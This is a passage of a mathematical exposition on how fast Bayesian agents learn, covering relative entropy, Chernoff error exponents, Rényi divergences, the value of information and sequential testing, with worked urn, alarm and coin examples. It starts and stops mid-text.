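| Source | Nats per check if faulty | Nats per check if sound |
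|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| Casing | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Both | 0.226 | 0.152 |

They add because the log-likelihood ratios of independent signals add, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Van Erven and Harremoës show that this holds for any number of independent sources, even infinitely many, and even if the sources differ from one another.

If the signals aren't independent, the sum can be badly wrong. A second alarm wired to the same detector repeats the first, so it adds no information. Even an independent source adds no information if its distribution is the same in both states.

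In their theory of the cost of producing information, Pomatto and colleagues take additivity as an axiom, so two independent experiments cost the sum of their separate costs. They also assume that an experiment costs half as much if it has a 50% chance of producing no result, and that cost depends only on an experiment's informational content and varies continuously. Every cost function that satisfies these conditions is a weighted sum of relative entropies. Each ordered pair of states has its own weight, so showing that a machine is faulty can cost more or less than showing that it is sound.

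Relative entropy differs from mutual information, which is the average amount by which an experiment reduces the agent's uncertainty, as measured by entropy. For example, a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and the agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. The first flip reduces the agent's uncertainty by 0.19 nats on average, but even infinitely many flips can reduce it by only 0.69 nats, the amount the agent started with. The relative entropy is 0.83 nats per flip, and its total has no limit, because every flip adds that much on average to the log odds for the truth, even when the agent is already nearly certain.

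### Merging signals

An agent often sees less than the full signal. A control panel might show one light for several kinds of fault, or a clerk might record only "high" or "low". Merging signals, or altering them in a way that doesn't depend on the state, can't increase relative entropy (the *data-processing inequality*).

To prove it for merging, suppose the agent can no longer tell two signals apart. Their probabilities are p₁ and p₂ under P, adding up to p, and q₁ and q₂ under Q, adding up to q. Before the merger they contribute p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) to D(P||Q), and afterwards they contribute p ln(p/q). The loss is

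p × [(p₁/p) ln((p₁/p)/(q₁/q)) + (p₂/p) ln((p₂/p)/(q₂/q))]

The expression in square brackets is itself a relative entropy, which compares how probable the two signals are in each state, given that one of them has occurred. Relative entropy is never negative, so the merger can't increase D(P||Q), and it leaves D(P||Q) unchanged only if the two signals have the same likelihood ratio. *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields* (Ghurye, 1968) extends a result of Kullback and Leibler to show in more general settings that the information lost equals the conditional information left out.

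Kullback and Leibler's 1951 paper ends with an example, which the blog post *Kullback and Leibler* (2014) works through. Four signals each have probability 0.25 in state A. In state B their probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. The agent learns only which of two groups the signal belongs to. Recalculated in nats, the learning rates are:

| What the agent can distinguish | Nats per signal if A is true | Nats per signal if B is true |
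|---|---|---|
| All four signals | 0.239 | 0.218 |
| 1 or 2 from 3 or 4 | 0.223 | 0.193 |
| 1 from the rest | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| 3 from the rest | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| 1 or 3 from 2 or 4 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 from the rest | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The best grouping keeps 93% of the rate if A is true and 88% if B is true. It works well because signals 1 and 2 both favour B, while 3 and 4 both favour A. Grouping 1 with 3 loses more than 90% of the rate because it mixes evidence for B with evidence for A. Merging can also change which state the agent learns faster. An agent who can distinguish all four signals learns A faster, but one who can only distinguish signal 1 from the rest learns B faster.

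Kullback and Leibler compared groupings by the sum of the two relative entropies. The *Kullback and Leibler* post suggests that the smaller of the two would be a more cautious measure, because the evidence grows at least that fast whichever state is true. Here both measures favour the same grouping.

Some outcomes would count so strongly against a false hypothesis that the Probabilistic Refutation Theorem would not apply. Hawthorne merges such an outcome with a milder one, which can satisfy the theorem's condition. Merging lowers the expected quality of information, so the resulting guarantee is weaker but still valid.

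Rounding a measurement is also a form of merging. Suppose a gauge's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one degree, and their mean is one degree higher when the machine is faulty. Each exact reading provides 0.5 nats on average. A warning light that comes on above the midpoint between the two means provides 0.31 nats, about 62% as much. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that dividing the scale finely enough brings the rate arbitrarily close to that of exact readings.

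### Noise

Noise that depends only on the original signal can't raise the relative entropy either. An agent who sees both the original signal and the noisy version learns no more than from the original alone, because the noisy version's probabilities given the original are the same in both states and cancel out of the likelihood ratio. Seeing only the noisy version merges all the pairs that share it, and merging signals can't raise the relative entropy.

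How much noise slows learning depends on whether the agent can see when it has occurred. If the connection to the alarm loses half the results and the agent knows which ones are missing, both learning rates fall by exactly half, to 0.072 and 0.036.

Suppose instead that the connection reverses 5% of the results, turning alarms into silence and silence into alarms, and the agent can't tell which. The agent now sees an alarm in 14% of checks on a faulty machine and 5.9% of checks on a sound one. Alarms from a sound machine are much more common than before, and most of them come from connection errors, so an alarm multiplies the odds on a fault by only 2.4 instead of 10. As a result, the learning rate falls from 0.144 to 0.044 if the machine is faulty, a drop of about 70%, and from 0.071 to 0.034 if it is sound.

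## Deciding after a fixed number of draws: the chance of error falls at a different rate

Suppose the agent must name the urn after n draws. As before, the urn has either six red balls in ten or four in ten. The prior odds are even, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The best rule is to name the urn with more of the colour that came up more often, and to toss a coin after a tie. In the long run, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.0204) per draw. This is slower than the factor of e^(−0.081) that one might expect from the log odds on the truth, which grow by 0.081 per draw in the long run.

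### The error exponent

Suppose the agent faces the red urn, with distribution P, and let Q be the green urn's distribution. Let S be the total log-likelihood ratio in favour of green. The agent can be wrong only if S is zero or more.

Baker (2022), in *Consumer Theory for Cheap Information*, bounds the chance of this with Markov's inequality, which limits the probability that a positive quantity reaches 1 to at most its mean. For any positive t, S is at least zero exactly when e^(tS) is at least 1. The draws are independent, so the mean of e^(tS) is a product of n equal factors:

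probability that S ≥ 0 ≤ (Σ P(x) (Q(x)/P(x))^t)ⁿ = (Σ P(x)^(1−t) Q(x)^t)ⁿ

This holds for every positive t, so the agent can use whichever t gives the smallest bound. The sum equals 1 at t = 0 and at t = 1 and is lower in between, so the minimum lies between them. Writing t for 1 − t changes nothing in the minimum, which is usually given as

ρ = minimum over t between 0 and 1 of Σ P(x)^t Q(x)^(1−t)

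By symmetry, the minimum for the urns is at t = 1/2, so ρ = 2√(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.9798. The chance of error after n draws is therefore at most 0.9798ⁿ.

An upper bound alone would leave open whether the chance of error falls faster than this. Cramér's theorem, which the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér published in 1938, settles the matter. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be i.i.d. with mean below a. Under mild conditions, the probability that their sum is at least na falls exponentially, at the rate

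K*(a) = maximum over t ≥ 0 of (ta − ln E[e^(tX)])

where E stands for the mean. If X is the log-likelihood ratio for the false state and a is zero, this rate is −ln ρ. So Markov's inequality already gives the right exponent. The quantity −ln ρ is the Chernoff information, after the statistician Herman Chernoff, who used it to compare tests in *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis* (1952). For the urns it is 0.0204.

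The central limit theorem can't, in general, give the rate at which the chance of error falls. As Baker points out, it describes how an average varies within a distance of order 1/√n of its mean, but an error requires the average log-likelihood ratio to fall on the wrong side of zero, which is a fixed distance from its mean.

### Samples that are half red

The red urn leads the agent astray when it produces a sample with no more reds than greens, and the likeliest way for that to happen is a sample that is almost exactly half red. Sanov's theorem gives the probability of such a sample. In the rough form in *Information Theory and Large Deviations in the Foundations of Statistics*, a set of online notes, the chance that n signals from P look like a sample from some other distribution R is about e^(−nD(R||P)). With R as an urn that is half red,

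D(R||P) = ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204

which is the Chernoff information again. The learning rate is the relative entropy between the two urns, and the error exponent is the relative entropy from a point halfway between them. To mislead the agent, the red urn doesn't have to imitate the green one, only to get halfway there.

The bound is far too high. For 100 draws it is 0.13, about six times the exact chance of error, 0.022. Comparing the red urn with a half-red urn shows why. Any particular sequence of 50 reds and 50 greens is 0.9798¹⁰⁰, or 0.13, times as probable from the red urn as from the half-red urn. The half-red urn produces a tie in only 8% of runs of 100, so the red urn produces one with probability 0.08 × 0.13, or 0.010. Each further red replaced by a green makes a sequence 2/3 as probable, and no other split has as many sequences as a tie. Samples with more greens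 than reds are therefore, in total, at most 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2 times as probable as a tie. The coin toss gets half the ties wrong, so the chance of error is at most 2.5 times the chance of a tie.

In a half-red urn the chance of a tie is about √(2/(πn)), so for large n the chance of error is close to 2ρⁿ/√n. The factor of 1/√n doesn't affect the exponent in the limit, but it takes a long time to become unimportant:

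| Draws | 0.9798ⁿ | Exact chance of error | −ln(chance of error)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0232 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 0.0208 |

An agent who estimated the exponent from the first hundred draws would get nearly double the true value.

### Why it is about a quarter of the learning rate

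The error exponent for the urns, 0.0204, is very close to a quarter of 0.081. This happens with any two distributions that are close together. The reason is Turing's finding that normally distributed evidence has a variance of twice its mean. After n signals the mean is nD, so the variance is 2nD. A normal quantity with mean m and variance v falls below zero with a probability whose exponential part is e^(−m²/(2v)), which here is

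e^(−(nD)²/(4nD)) = e^(−nD/4)

When the distributions are close, the normal approximation is good enough to give the exponent, despite Baker's warning, because zero is only a small fraction of a standard deviation from the mean of a single step. For normally distributed signals with equal variances, the exponent is exactly a quarter of the learning rate. The gauge whose readings average one standard deviation higher on a faulty machine has a learning rate of 0.5 and an error exponent of 0.125.

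### The same exponent in both states

The distributions are further apart in the machine alarm example. The alarm sounds in 10% of checks if the machine is faulty and 1% if it is sound, so the learning rate is 0.144 if the machine is faulty and 0.071 if it is sound. With faulty as P, the sum is smallest at t = 0.59, which gives an error exponent of 0.0256. This is 18% of the learning rate for a faulty machine and 36% of the rate for a sound one.

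There is only one exponent because, as Tamuz shows, exchanging the two states replaces t with 1 − t and leaves the minimum unchanged. An agent with even prior odds concludes that the machine is faulty if the alarm has sounded in more than 3.97% of checks, the rate at which the evidence from alarms and silences exactly cancels. The agent errs if the observed alarm rate falls to that level for a faulty machine or rises above it for a sound one. The relative entropy from 3.97% to 10% is 0.0256, the same as from 3.97% to 1%.

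The two kinds of error can have different probabilities even when both fall at the same exponential rate. After 100 checks, the agent decides that a machine is faulty if there have been at least four alarms. It wrongly clears 0.8% of faulty machines and wrongly rejects 1.8% of sound ones. A different prior, or treating one error as worse than the other, would move the cut-off and change both percentages, but only by factors that stay bounded as the number of checks grows.

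### The average posterior and the typical one

The two rates also appear within the agent's beliefs. If the urn is again the red one, the median posterior probability of the green urn after 100 draws is about 0.0003. The average, over all the samples the red urn might produce, is 0.033, about a hundred times as high. After 1,000 draws the median is 6 × 10⁻³⁶ and the average is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The average falls at the slower rate. To see why, let P(s) and Q(s) be the probabilities of a whole sample s from the red and green urns. From even odds, the average posterior of the green urn when the red one is true is

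Σ P(s) × Q(s)/(P(s) + Q(s))

Each term is at most the smaller of P(s) and Q(s), and at least half that value. The chance of error, averaged over the two urns, is half the sum of these smaller values, because the agent always names the urn under which the sample was more probable. The average posterior of the false state is therefore between one and two times the chance of error, so it has the same exponent. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the formula, so an agent with even prior odds assigns the same average probability to the false state whichever state is true. This holds even for the alarm, where the learning rates differ by a factor of two.

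In 18% of runs of 100 draws from the red urn, the two colours end up within ten balls of each other, and these runs contribute 95% of the average posterior of the green urn. Such close finishes become exponentially rare as n grows, but they still largely determine the average at any given n.

### What one more signal is worth

The economists Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, use the error exponent to put a value on signals. Their agent has finitely many actions, picks a number of signals in advance, looks at them all and then acts. They call ρ the *efficiency index* of the signal. A lower index means a better signal. Compared with knowing the state, the agent's expected loss from seeing only n signals is approximately

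cρⁿ/√n

The constant c depends on the signal, the prior and the payoffs. The exponential part depends only on ρ, which depends only on the signal. If two sources have different indices, every such agent prefers n signals from the source with the lower index once n is large enough, and how large n must be depends on the agent.

The value of one more signal also falls exponentially, at the same rate. If signals have a fixed price p, the agent buys until the next one is worth less than p, so the number bought is approximately

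ln p / ln ρ

for very low prices. Moscarini and Smith's full formula includes a correction for the square root and the constant, and at low enough prices it is accurate to within one signal.

For the urns, suppose a correct answer earns a prize. A direct calculation gives the following demand:

| Price of a draw, as a share of the prize | Draws bought |
|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | about 270 |
| One in a million | about 375 |
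| One in ten million | about 480 |

Each tenfold cut in price adds a little over 100 draws, approaching ln 10/0.0204, or 113, as prices fall. The simple ratio ln p / ln ρ therefore predicts the response to a price cut fairly well. But it predicts the level of demand poorly, giving 677 draws instead of 375 at a price of one in a million.

At a given low price, a buyer purchases fewer observations of a better signal, because n observations of it leave less uncertainty for the next one to remove.

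Moscarini and Smith assume that the log-likelihood ratio is not a *lattice* variable, meaning that its possible values don't all lie on an evenly spaced grid. This assumption fails for the urns and the alarm, because the ratio takes only two values in each, and two values always fit on such a grid. With even prior odds and equal costs, every even-numbered draw from the urns is worthless. After 99 draws, for example, one colour leads by at least one ball. The hundredth draw can at most turn a lead of one into a tie, which gives the agent no reason to prefer either answer, so the chance of error is the same after 100 draws as after 99. Moscarini and Smith prove that, under their assumption, the value of an extra signal eventually falls steadily and always stays positive, but for the urns it alternates between positive and zero. The error still has the order ρⁿ/√n, with a constant that alternates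 between 1.99 for even n and 1.95 for odd n.

Baker extends the theory to an agent who can buy from several sources, and finds that when there are two states and information is cheap, the agent does best to spend the whole budget on one source. Unlike relative entropies, error exponents are not additive. The machine's casing has the same probabilities as the urns, so its exponent is 0.0204. The alarm's is 0.0256. Combined, the two sources have an exponent of 0.0456, slightly less than the sum of 0.0460, because their minima are at different values of t and a combined sample has to use the same t for both.

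### When one source is better for everyone

In Moscarini and Smith's ranking, the necessary number of signals can depend on the agent's prior and payoffs. The statistician David Blackwell's earlier comparison is much stricter. He called one source more informative than another if every decision maker does at least as well with it, whatever their prior and payoffs. Equivalently, someone could reproduce the worse source's signals by adding noise to the better one's. Most pairs of sources can't be compared in this way.

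Even if neither of two sources is more informative in Blackwell's sense for a single signal, one can be more informative for every large enough sample. Azrieli (2014) shows this in *Comment on the Law of Large Demand for Information*, correcting Moscarini and Smith's claim that if neither source is more informative for one signal, neither is for n signals. Azrieli's criterion, which requires n signals from one source to be more informative than n from the other for all large n, is strictly weaker than Blackwell's and strictly stronger than Moscarini and Smith's.

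One of Azrieli's examples compares a source that reveals the state half the time and is otherwise silent with a source that always answers and is right 90% of the time. An agent with even prior odds and one signal should choose the second source, because the first leads to a correct decision only 75% of the time, counting lucky guesses. With n signals, the first source leaves the agent guessing only if it is silent every time, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. For the second source, ρ is 2√(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.6, so the chance of error falls more slowly as signals accumulate. From ten signals on, the first source gives this agent the lower chance of error, and for large enough samples it is better for every decision maker.

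Azrieli left open how to recognise such pairs from their single-signal distributions. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, found the answer for two states. It uses a family of measures that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. The Rényi divergence of order t is

R_t(P||Q) = (1/(t − 1)) ln Σ P(x)^t Q(x)^(1−t)

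As t approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order t approaches relative entropy, and as t grows without limit, it approaches the largest log-likelihood ratio any signal can give. The sum inside its logarithm is the same sum whose minimum gives the error exponent. Mu and colleagues consider pairs of sources whose largest log-likelihood ratios differ and whose smallest ones also differ. They prove that one source in such a pair is better than the other for every decision maker in all large samples exactly when its Rényi divergence is higher at every positive order t and in both states.

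The alarm and the casing show how sources can fail this test:

| Order t | Alarm, if faulty | Alarm, if sound | Casing, either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| 1 (relative entropy) | 0.144 | 0.071 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.086 | 0.154 |
| Infinity | 2.303 | 0.095 | 0.405 |

The alarm has the better error exponent, so each agent with finitely many actions eventually prefers it. But when the machine is sound, the alarm's divergences of order 1 and above are lower than the casing's, so neither source is better for every agent at any sample size.

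Who would still choose the casing? In their proof, Mu and colleagues construct a decision problem for each order t, and the one for order 1 is equivalent to a simple bet. The agent names any number L, receives L if the machine is sound and pays e^L if it is faulty. The best choice of L is the log odds that the machine is sound. From even prior odds, the expected payoff after n signals works out at

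½ (n D(sound||faulty) − 1)

With 100 checks this is 3.55 for the casing and 3.07 for the alarm, and the gap widens with every check. This agent keeps gaining, without limit, as it becomes more confident that a sound machine is sound, whereas an agent who only has to choose between "sound" and "faulty" gains nothing from more confidence once the choice is clear.

The bets for other orders depend on other features of the evidence, and in each of them the source with the higher divergence of that order does better at every sample size. A single number is therefore not enough to rank sources for everyone. In Cramér's theorem, only the rate at a = 0 matters for an agent with a fixed decision, because the agent changes its choice at fixed log odds, which are negligible next to n. A ranking for everyone must also cover agents whose thresholds are proportional to n, and as a varies, the maximum in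 Cramér's formula moves through all values of t.

Mu and colleagues also find that if Moscarini and Smith's ranking covered agents with infinitely many actions, it would match the large-sample ranking except on borderline pairs. The two rankings differ on the alarm because Moscarini and Smith exclude bets like the one above.

Even when two sources can't be ranked, signals from one can replace signals from the other at some rate. The *dominance ratio* of the first source to the second is the largest number of the second's signals that each of the first's can replace, in large samples and for every decision maker. It equals the lowest ratio of the first's Rényi divergence to the second's, over all orders and both states. One check of the alarm is worth at least 0.235 checks of the casing, which is the ratio of the strongest evidence each can give for a sound machine (0.095 for the alarm and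 0.405 for the casing). The same calculation in the other direction shows that it is worth at most about six. The width of this range is a reasonable measure of how much the alarm's value depends on what the agent wants to know.

### Relative entropy as a cost

Suppose a measure of how far apart two distributions are adds up over independent signals, never rises when signals are merged, and is finite whenever the likelihood ratios are bounded. Mu and colleagues use their ranking to show that any such measure is a weighted combination of Rényi divergences. Many of these combinations could serve as the cost of producing information. Pomatto and colleagues single out relative entropy by assuming that an experiment that works with probability α costs α times as much as the same experiment when it is certain to work.

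Under these assumptions, a ticket that gives 1,000 draws from the urn with probability 1/1,000, and otherwise nothing, costs the same as one ordinary draw. It also provides the same 0.081 nats on average. But it is far worse for making decisions. The agent usually gets nothing, so the ticket's error exponent is only 0.001, a twentieth of the urn's. Tamuz uses such diluted experiments to show that the other Rényi divergences violate the assumption.

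The linear theory assumes that a random mixture of two experiments costs exactly the average of their costs, which is open to dispute. *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence* (Bordoli and Iijima, 2025) assumes only that the mixture costs no more than the average, and allows a bundle of different experiments to cost less than the sum of its parts. The resulting costs involve Rényi divergences as well as relative entropy. The motivation is partly empirical. Under the linear theory, an agent facing two states never needs more than two actions, but in laboratory experiments by Dean and Neligh with two states and three actions, a significant proportion of subjects used all three.

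### Holding one error fixed

So far, both kinds of error have shrunk together, but often the two need different treatment. A factory, for example, might accept condemning 5% of sound machines and want to miss as few faulty ones as possible. *Chernoff Efficiency and Deficiency* (Kallenberg, 1982) contrasts Chernoff's approach, in which both error probabilities go to zero, with one that treats them unequally.

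If one error probability is held fixed, the best achievable rate for the other is again a relative entropy, a result known as Stein's lemma. Suppose the agent may reject P at most 5% of the time when P is true. The agent must then accept nearly all samples that are typical of P. If Q is true instead, the agent wrongly accepts P only when the sample looks like one from P, and by Sanov's theorem the chance of that falls at the rate D(P||Q).

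For the factory, P describes a sound machine, so the chance of missing a fault falls at a rate of 0.071 per check. If the factory instead fixed the share of faulty machines it misses, the chance of condemning a sound one would fall at a rate of 0.144 per check.

The advantage over a balanced rule is small at first. With 100 draws from the urns, naming the red urn if at least 52 are red gives a 4.2% chance of missing the red urn and a 1.0% chance of missing the green one. The majority rule gives a 2.2% chance of each error. The cut-off has to stay a couple of standard deviations below 60%, so it gets close to 60% only with many more draws.

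### Choosing when to stop

Fixing the number of draws in advance is wasteful, because in some runs the answer is clear after 40 draws, while in others the colours have still come up equally often after 100. An agent who can watch the odds and stop when they are high enough uses fewer draws in the first case and more in the second.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this idea in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In his *sequential probability ratio test*, the agent sets an upper and a lower limit for the likelihood ratio, keeps drawing while the ratio is between them, and decides as soon as it reaches either limit. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no other test with error probabilities at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

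The average number of draws depends on the learning rate. By an identity of Wald's, the expected total of the steps up to the moment of stopping equals the expected number of steps times the mean step. If the agent wants odds of 1,000 to 1, the log odds at stopping are about ln 1,000, or 6.9, in nearly every run, so

expected number of draws ≈ 6.9/0.081 ≈ 85

The actual average is 90 because the odds first pass 1,000 to 1 when one colour is 18 balls ahead, and by then they are about 1,480 to 1. Allowing for this overshoot is harder in general. In *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations*, Wald found that the earlier limits on the average were too far apart to be useful when the mean step is near zero, and derived closer ones.

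The agent who stops at a lead of 18 is wrong once in about 1,480 runs. To be as reliable with a fixed number of draws, it would need about 250, nearly three times the average number it takes to reach that lead. As the required reliability rises, this ratio approaches 0.081/0.0204, or almost four. The number of draws needed to reach a lead of 18 has a standard deviation of about 46, and roughly one run in a hundred takes more than 250.

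When the agent can choose when to stop, the number of checks it needs again depends on the true state. At the alarm's two learning rates, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 48 checks if the machine is faulty and 97 if it is sound, ignoring overshoot. An agent with a fixed number of checks must plan for ambiguous samples, which are equally unlikely in either state, whereas a sequential test lets it keep checking until the ambiguity is gone.

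## Several coins, and a coin of unknown bias: the closest rival sets the speed

An agent holds one of three coins, which land heads with probability 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and tosses it repeatedly to find out which one it is. Whichever coin it is, the truth now has two rivals, and the evidence against them builds up at different rates. In nats per toss:

| True coin | Evidence against 0.5 | Evidence against 0.6 | Evidence against 0.9 | Learning rate |
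|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | 0.020 | 0.511 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | – | 0.311 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.226 | – | 0.226 |

The learning rate is the smaller of the two relative entropies in each row. If the coin is fair, a typical 100 tosses give 50 heads. Starting from equal priors, the agent then assigns a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²³ to the 0.9 coin but still assigns 11% to the 0.6 coin, the closest rival, which accounts for almost all the remaining doubt.

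### Why the smallest relative entropy governs

Let R be the sum of the odds on each rival against the truth. The total probability of all the false states is R/(1 + R). With k rivals, R is at least the largest of these odds and at most k times the largest. So ln R exceeds the log of the largest odds by at most ln k, and this gap divided by n shrinks to zero as n grows.

The two-state proof applies to each rival separately, so on almost every sequence the log odds on a rival Q, divided by n, converge to −D(P||Q), where P is the true distribution. The largest odds belong in the end to the rival with the smallest relative entropy. The total probability of the false states therefore falls at the rate

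minimum over rivals Q of D(P||Q)

*Learning without Recall in Directed Circles and Rooted Trees* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2016) derives this formula for a single Bayesian agent before turning to networks.

The prior can put a more distant rival ahead of the closest one for a while. Suppose the agent starts 98% sure of the 0.9 coin and gives the other two 1% each. If the coin is fair, the log odds of 0.9 against 0.6 fall by 0.49 nats per toss on average, and the 0.6 coin overtakes after nine or ten tosses. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, compares updating to natural selection, with each hypothesis as a type in a population and its likelihood as its fitness. In those terms, the speed at which the fittest type takes over depends in the long run on the second fittest, however common the others were at the start.

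The minimum also affects which extra evidence is worth having. Suppose the agent has a crude scale that reads "heavy" 60% of the time for the 0.6 coin and 40% of the time for each of the other two. If the coin is fair, weighing alone can't distinguish it from the 0.9 coin, so the learning rate from weighing alone is zero. But each reading provides an average of 0.081 nats against the 0.6 coin, the rival that tossing is slowest to rule out. One toss and one weighing together provide an average of 0.101 nats against the 0.6 coin and 0.511 against the 0.9 coin, so the learning rate is about five times that of a toss alone.

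If the agent must choose between tossing and weighing the coin at each step, the speed of learning depends on the average relative entropy, weighted by how often it does each. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) uses this average for an experimenter who chooses among several measurements as the data come in. If the coin is fair, the best mix is about one toss to six weighings, which gives a rate of 0.072 per step. At that mix, the evidence against both rivals grows equally fast, and any change would slow it for one of them. The best mix depends on the true coin, so the agent has to adjust it as its beliefs change.

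### The hardest pair of states

For decisions after a fixed number of tosses, Chernoff information, the error exponent for a pair of states, measures how close two coins are. This exponent is 0.0051 for the 0.5 and 0.6 coins, 0.068 for 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.112 for 0.5 and 0.9.

Moscarini and Smith prove that the pair with the lowest value sets the error exponent for the whole problem, whatever the agent's prior and payoffs, provided the prior excludes no state and one pair is strictly the hardest. In large samples, the agent's expected loss from not knowing the state is approximately

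(probability that the truth is in the hardest pair) × (expected loss of an agent who knows that it is)

One half of the proof compares the real agent with a better-informed one, who is told the state unless it is one of the two states that are hardest to tell apart. Extra information can't hurt, so the real agent loses at least as much. The other half shows that, as signals accumulate, all other confusions together become exponentially rare compared with confusions between those two states.

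The error rate depends heavily on which coin the agent has. With equal priors and equally bad mistakes, an agent with the 0.5 or the 0.6 coin names the wrong one in about 0.07% of runs after 1,000 tosses. After the same number of tosses, an agent with the 0.9 coin is wrong less than once in 10³⁰ runs.

The error exponent is the same in both states when there are only two, but it can differ between states when there are three. In *Learning Efficiency of Multi-Agent Information Structures*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2022) calculate an exponent for each state, using only the pairs that include it. The exponent is 0.0051 if the true coin's bias is 0.5 or 0.6, and 0.068 if it is 0.9. They prove that the chance that the agent's confidence in the true state is still below any fixed level, such as 99%, falls at that rate. When this chance is averaged over the prior, the smallest exponent determines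 the rate, which gives Moscarini and Smith's result again.

The closest rival for beliefs isn't always the closest one for decisions. Suppose the true coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and its rivals are 0.7 and 0.99:

| Rival | Relative entropy from 0.9 | Chernoff information with 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.116 | 0.034 |
| 0.99 | 0.144 | 0.026 |

On almost every long sequence, 0.7 ends up the more probable of the two rivals. Yet when an agent with this coin names the wrong bias after a large fixed number of tosses, it usually names 0.99. Most of the evidence against 0.99 comes from tails, each of which lowers its odds relative to the true bias by a factor of ten. Tails are infrequent, and a run with too few to rule out 0.99 is more likely than a run with enough extra tails to suggest 0.7.

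### A coin that could have any bias

Let the coin's *bias*, its probability of heads, be any number from 0 to 1. We can approach this case by adding more and more coins. With 101 coins, whose biases are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the closest rivals to a fair coin have biases of 0.49 and 0.51. The learning rate is 0.0002, and the agent typically needs about 26,000 tosses to be 99% sure of the truth. With 1,001 evenly spaced coins, the rate is 0.000002, and the agent needs about 2.6 million tosses. The rate shrinks to zero as the spacing between biases shrinks to zero.

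In the limit, the agent has a uniform prior over all the biases. There is no closest rival, because there is always another bias between the true one and any rival. The step in the proof that used the number of rivals k also fails, since k is infinite. Each exact value of the bias, including the true one, has probability zero before the first toss and after every toss.

The agent does have a probability *density*, which gives the probability of an interval as the area under a curve. After h heads and t tails, the density at a bias q is proportional to qʰ(1 − q)ᵗ. With 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the density at 0.5 is about 25, up from 1 under the prior. With 50,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, it is about 250. So the density at the true bias grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses.

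### Regions away from the truth

Belief in whole regions behaves much more like belief in one of three coins. If f is the observed proportion of heads, the logarithm of qʰ(1 − q)ᵗ is −nD(f||q) plus a term that doesn't depend on q. Hence

posterior density at q ∝ prior density at q × e^(−nD(f||q))

Polson and Zantedeschi (2025) use this form in *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* for signals with any finite number of possible values. As n grows, f approaches the true bias, and the density at each false value falls exponentially. In a region that excludes an interval around the truth, the values closest to the truth in relative entropy soon hold nearly all the region's probability. The region's probability therefore falls exponentially at a rate equal to the smallest relative entropy from the truth to any value in the region.

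When the coin is fair, the closest point in the region of biases above 0.6 is 0.6, so the rate is 0.0204, the same as for a single rival at 0.6. For 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the exponential factor is e^(−20.4), or 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. The exact posterior probability is lower, about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, because the full expression includes a further factor of about 1.9/√n, which does not affect the rate in the limit.

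The law of large numbers makes the average log-likelihood ratio converge to the relative entropy at each bias separately, but a region contains infinitely many biases, and their averages might converge at very different speeds. An earlier theorem of James Fu and Robert Kass required the largest error over all parameter values to shrink to zero. Even the coin fails this condition. If the true bias is 0.5, the size of the error at q is the difference between the observed fraction of heads f and 0.5, times the log odds ln(q/(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1.

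Fu and Kass (1988), in *The Exponential Rates of Convergence of Posterior Distributions*, relax the requirement by letting the error be larger for values further from the truth, as long as it shrinks to zero relative to some fixed function of the value. For the coin, that function can be the log odds of q. Under this weaker requirement and some smoothness conditions, they prove that the posterior probability of the parameter lying more than ε above its most probable value falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the relative entropy from the truth to a point ε higher. The same holds for ε below. In their example, a normal distribution with variance 1 and a normal prior on its unknown mean, the rate is ε²/2 in both directions.

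Sanov's theorem, which gives the chance of misleading samples, also minimises a relative entropy over a region, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. The chance that a fair coin shows at least 90% heads falls at the rate D(0.9||0.5), which is 0.368. After an even split of heads and tails, the posterior probability that the bias is at least 0.9 falls at the rate D(0.5||0.9), which is 0.511. Ganesh and O'Connell, in *A large deviation principle for Dirichlet posteriors*, explain that the order reverses because Sanov's theorem concerns the probability of a sample given the true distribution, whereas the posterior is the probability of a distribution given the sample.

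The difference can be infinite. A fair coin shows n heads in a row with probability 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks at an exponential rate of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per toss. But a coin that always lands heads can't produce a tail, so one tail rules it out.

Ganesh and O'Connell's theorem covers Dirichlet priors, a family that includes the uniform prior on a coin's bias. Macci and Piccioni (2021), in *An inverse Sanov theorem for exponential families*, compare the posterior with the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. For a coin, this is the observed proportion of heads. They find that the two rates are not always the same relative entropy with its arguments exchanged, even in families that contain the true distribution.

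### The width of the posterior

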